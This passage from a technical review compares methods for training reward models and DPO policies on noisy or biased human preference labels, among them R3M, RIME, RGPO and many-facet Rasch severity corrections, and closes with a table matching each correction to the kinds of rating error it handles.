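δᵢ = max( log(1/λ − 1) − (r(winner) − r(loser)), 0 )

At λ = 0.5 the logarithm is zero, so a pick gets an allowance only if the reward model scores the rejected answer above the chosen one. If the rejected answer scores 3 points higher, the allowance is 3 and the pick's influence on the reward gap falls from 0.95 to 0.5, so R3M limits the influence of a suspect label without removing it.

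Bukharin and colleagues prove, for a simplified task, that the error in R3M's learned reward vanishes as data grows if the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the number of comparisons. A constant flip rate of 20% does not meet that condition, though R3M may still help in practice. In simulations with three robots, three kinds of rating error and three levels of each, R3M earned a higher average return than standard training in 26 of 27 settings, but many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The largest improvement was for a hopping robot, which earned 65% of its true-reward return with R3M and 36% with standard training. When many errors fell on the pairs with the clearest difference in quality, both methods did badly, and R3M earned at most 26% of the true-reward return.

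The researchers also trained Llama-2-7B on human comparisons without adding noise. With Claude 3 Sonnet as the judge, the R3M policy's answer beat the reference policy's 64.1% of the time for dialogue and 62.1% for summaries, compared with 59.9% and 57.7% for ordinary DPO. Each task had 800 test prompts, so these gains of about four points could partly be due to chance. A simpler filter, which dropped pairs with small learned reward gaps and retrained, did slightly better than R3M on summaries but worse than ordinary DPO on dialogue.

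R3M gave allowances to 1.2% of the HH-RLHF comparisons, whereas Pan and colleagues flagged 39% of that dataset using Cleanlab. The two analyses may have used somewhat different versions of the data, but the difference still shows that the estimated share of bad labels depends heavily on the method.

Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, go further and discard or reverse suspect labels. For each recorded pick, they calculate −log p, where p is the probability that the reward model gives to that pick. RIME keeps picks below a lower limit, reverses picks above an upper limit, and drops those in between. The lower limit is:

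−log ρ + 0.5ρ + β × s

Here ρ is the largest loss among the labels that RIME trusted at the last update, s is the standard deviation of −log p across comparisons, and β falls from 3 to 1 during training. If ρ = 0.2 and s = 0.5, RIME drops picks with a probability below 4% when β is 3 and below 11% when β is 1. It reverses a pick only if its probability is below 0.1%. Because an untrained reward model would select labels badly, the researchers first train it on a reward for exploring unfamiliar situations.

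With 30% of labels flipped at random, RIME raised a simulated robot's success rate at pressing a button from 22% to 80%, and at hammering from 9% to 59%. Dropping up to 30% of the labels with the highest loss raised them to 74% and 38%. Label smoothing made little difference. Halving the number of comparisons cut RIME's success rate at pressing the button to 39%.

The test with real people was much smaller. Five students with no background in robotics compared clips of a simulated robot learning to do backflips, and RIME learned consecutive backflips from 100 comparisons. RIME clearly outperformed the standard method, although nearly 40% of the students' choices disagreed with an expert's hand-written reward. Under that measure, any choice that departed from one expert's idea of a good backflip was an error.

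RIME cannot find a wrong label unless the reward model's prediction strongly contradicts it. This may explain why RIME failed on the running task described earlier, when the errors fell on pairs that the reward model scored almost equally.

Other methods use different signs to detect bad labels. Pan and colleagues compare each label with the model's predictions for texts with similar meanings, then drop a chosen share of the data, starting with the worst fits. The developer still has to guess how much of the data is sound, and the method's guarantee covers only the examples that remain. Qu and colleagues learn a weight for each comparison by checking whether the policy's ranking stays the same when the prompt is translated into Chinese and back. Their method beat robust DPO in all six settings they tested. But when 40% of the labels in the dialogue data were flipped, wrong labels had an average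 weight of 0.50 and correct ones 0.52, so the weights barely distinguished them.

A developer can also compare each pick with the rankings of several reward models, and remove or reverse the picks that most of the models contradict. If each of five models ranks 20% of pairs wrongly, the majority is wrong on only 6% when their errors are independent, but still on 20% when all five make the same errors. Models trained on similar ratings are unlikely to make independent errors, which also limits the ensembles described earlier.

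Filtering raters' picks with a committee of models makes the data worse if the models share the raters' bias. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a confident wrong answer to the correct one, and every model on the committee has learned that preference. The committee rejects the 40% of picks that favour the correct answer. Before this filtering, the learned reward is 0.41 higher for the wrong answer than for the correct one. Afterwards, all the remaining picks favour the wrong answer, so the data no longer limit how large that gap can become.

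Filters can remove sincere minority views in the same way. If 10% of raters prefer blunt medical advice and the reward model has learned that rate accurately, it gives each of their picks a probability of 10%, which is below RIME's later limit of 11% in the example above. Before deleting labels, a developer should check who gave them. If most come from a few people who give the same answers when asked again, the labels probably express a preference. This check requires rater identities and repeated items, which the filters don't need.

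### Weighting raters by reliability

With rater identities, a developer can estimate who makes mistakes. Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), the method of Huang and colleagues, alternates between two estimates: the true preference in each comparison, and each rater's chance of recording A, B or a tie given that preference. It combines the labels for one comparison as follows:

probability that the true preference is t ∝ overall share of t × product of each rater's probability of giving their label if t is true

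Suppose A and B are equally common, ties never occur, and the raters err independently. One rater who is right 90% of the time picks A, while two who are each right 60% of the time pick B. The odds in favour of A are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)² = 4, so RGPO chooses A with 80% confidence although the majority chose B.

RGPO then gives each comparison a weight in the DPO loss. It first measures how evenly the votes split, counting each rater in proportion to their reliability:

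weight = ½ × (tanh((1 − H)/λ) + 1)

The entropy H is 1 for an even split and 0 for a unanimous vote. At λ = 1, the weight ranges from 0.5 to 0.88, so a contested comparison still has more than half the influence of a unanimous one.

Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on real ratings from MultiPref and HelpSteer2. On MultiPref, it raised a Llama-3-8B policy's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, from 43.7% to 46.6%. It lowered a Qwen2.5-7B policy's win rate on the same test from 78.2% to 77.1%, though that policy improved slightly on a second benchmark. Gains were much larger with SimPO, a variant of DPO that can be unstable on these datasets.

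Part of RGPO's benefit may come from discarding difficult comparisons. RGPO classified 29% of MultiPref comparisons as ties and dropped them from training, whereas counting all raters equally produced 12% ties. Dropping the comparisons on which raters reported the least confidence raised the Llama policy's win rate to 45.2%, an increase about half as large as RGPO's. The benchmarks measure general quality, so they would not show whether the dropped comparisons reflected a minority's wishes.

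The HelpSteer2 results are harder to interpret because the dataset doesn't identify raters. Huang and colleagues used each rating's position in the record instead, so if different people filled the same position, the reliability estimate describes a mixture of them. RGPO raised the Llama policy's win rate on Arena-Hard from 35.0% to 36.7%, but the model had scored 36.9% before any of this training.

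A reliability score needs many comparisons per rater and several raters per comparison. In MultiPref, most of the raters with very low scores had labelled only a few items. A careful rater who receives mostly hard pairs can also look less reliable than a careless one who receives easy pairs if the model doesn't account for difficulty. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) extends the classic model behind RGPO with terms for each item's difficulty and for how easy it is to guess.

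RGPO counts sincere minority views as errors, so a rater who consistently wants something unusual loses influence over every comparison they judge. *Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* avoids this for judgements of racism by grouping raters with similar perspectives. Each group gets its own severity score for every text, so the disagreement between groups remains in the data. A developer would still have to decide how a policy should respond to that disagreement.

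### Correcting scores for severity

Many-facet Rasch models correct differences in harshness without declaring anyone unreliable. With one criterion, and thresholds common to all raters, the formula given earlier reduces to:

log-odds of the higher of two neighbouring marks = quality − severity − threshold

After estimating these terms, the developer can calculate the score expected from a rater of average severity. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) calculates such "fair average" scores for essays by language learners, using the mean severity of 12 selected raters.

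Suppose a five-point scale has thresholds of −3, −1, 1 and 3, and average severity is zero. A harsh rater with a severity of 1 gives answers of similar quality an average score of 3.0. On this scale, an average of 3.0 means that quality minus severity is zero, so the answers' quality is 1. A rater of average severity would give them an average of 3.5. The correction shrinks near the top of the scale, where the harsh rater's average of 4.71 becomes 4.88, so adding half a point to all of this rater's scores would overcorrect the high ones.

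The correction requires knowing who gave each rating and having enough outputs rated by more than one person to link all the raters, directly or through other raters. It is unnecessary when raters compare outputs instead of scoring them. It matters most when scores are used directly as rewards or to compare systems that different people rated, as in the news-summary ranking by Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish.

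A Rasch model treats the average rater as fair. If most raters miss factual errors that one expert catches, the model cannot distinguish the expert's accuracy from harshness, so the correction raises the expert's marks towards those of the other raters.

Extra terms can correct biases that differ between raters. Sachdeva and Boudol placed nine language models on a hate-speech scale calibrated with human ratings, and all nine flagged comments more readily than the median human rater. Of the 126 terms for combinations of model and target group, 82 were statistically significant. For example, all nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their general severity predicted. These terms measure departures from the human scale, so they would not reveal a bias that the human raters shared.

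Removing differences in severity also leaves a lot of disagreement. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted a Rasch model to eight people's ratings of 1,600 news summaries. The model accounted for severity and the difficulty of each criterion, but its predictions still typically differed from individual ratings by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale. Those differences could come from slips, sincere disagreement or anything else the model leaves out.

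All of these Rasch studies analysed real ratings, but none trained a policy on the corrected scores. Their results are therefore more direct evidence that correction makes measurement fairer than that it improves training.

### Severity that depends on the previous item

An ordinary Rasch model gives the same result whatever order a rater works in. The *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* lets the previous item affect the next rating:

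average extra severity for the current item = ρ × quality of the previous item

If a rater's ρ is 0.5 and the previous answer had a quality of 1.2, the rater in the model is 0.6 harsher towards the next answer. If ρ is negative, a good answer makes the rater more lenient towards the next one. Raters' ability to tell good answers from bad ones can also change smoothly over the session in the model.

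Researchers tested the model on real ratings from 100 people who each smelled ten odours and answered four questions about them. The raters' discrimination between odours rose from 0.86 times its baseline at the first odour to about 1.10 times at the eighth or ninth, then dipped slightly. They seem to have improved with practice more than they tired. Evidence for the effect of the previous odour was weak, since the uncertainty ranges included zero even for the raters with the largest estimated effects.

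Most of the improvement in the model's predictive score (WAIC, where lower is better) came from terms that do not depend on order. Letting a rater's severity vary from odour to odour, and an odour's difficulty vary from question to question, improved the score by about 1,500 points, while the terms for order improved it by only 13.8.

This design needs rater identities, the order of the ratings, and shared items that link the raters. The odour study used different orders for different groups and included the same two odours in every set. If every rater saw the items in the same order, a developer could not separate the effect of practice from differences between early and late items. To detect a steady rise in severity over months, the developer would need to add a separate term for time and have raters score old outputs again to estimate it.

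### Matching corrections to errors

Some corrections change how training uses the labels without changing the labels themselves. Cautious ensembles penalise uncertain rewards, distributional reward models represent conflicting preferences, and discounting gives old comparisons less weight. In the table, "not needed" means a constant difference in severity already cancels within each comparison.

| Correction | Variance | Skew | Shared bias | Difference of values | Drift | Rater data needed |
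|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | Limits memorising, but shrinks gaps | Not needed | No | No | No | None |
| Robust DPO | Yes, if flips are uniform and e is right | Not needed | Can worsen | Can worsen | Can worsen | Repeated items, to estimate e |
| R3M | Yes, if errors are rare | Not needed | Can worsen | Can worsen | Can worsen | None |
| RIME and committee cleaning | Removes conspicuous errors | Not needed | Can worsen | Can worsen | Can worsen | None to run; identities and repeats to check deletions |
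| RGPO | Yes | Not needed | Can worsen | Can worsen | No | Identities and several raters per comparison |
| Static Rasch model | Only the part due to severity | Yes | No | No | Only turnover between harsh and lenient raters | Identities and overlap |
| Dynamic Rasch model | Only the part due to severity and order | Yes | No | No | Only effects of order within a session | Identities, overlap and rating order |
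| Cautious ensemble | Partly | Not needed | No | No | No | None |
| Distributional reward model | No | Not needed | No | Partly | No | None |
| Discounting old comparisons | Can worsen | Not needed | No | No | Yes, if preferences really changed | Dates |
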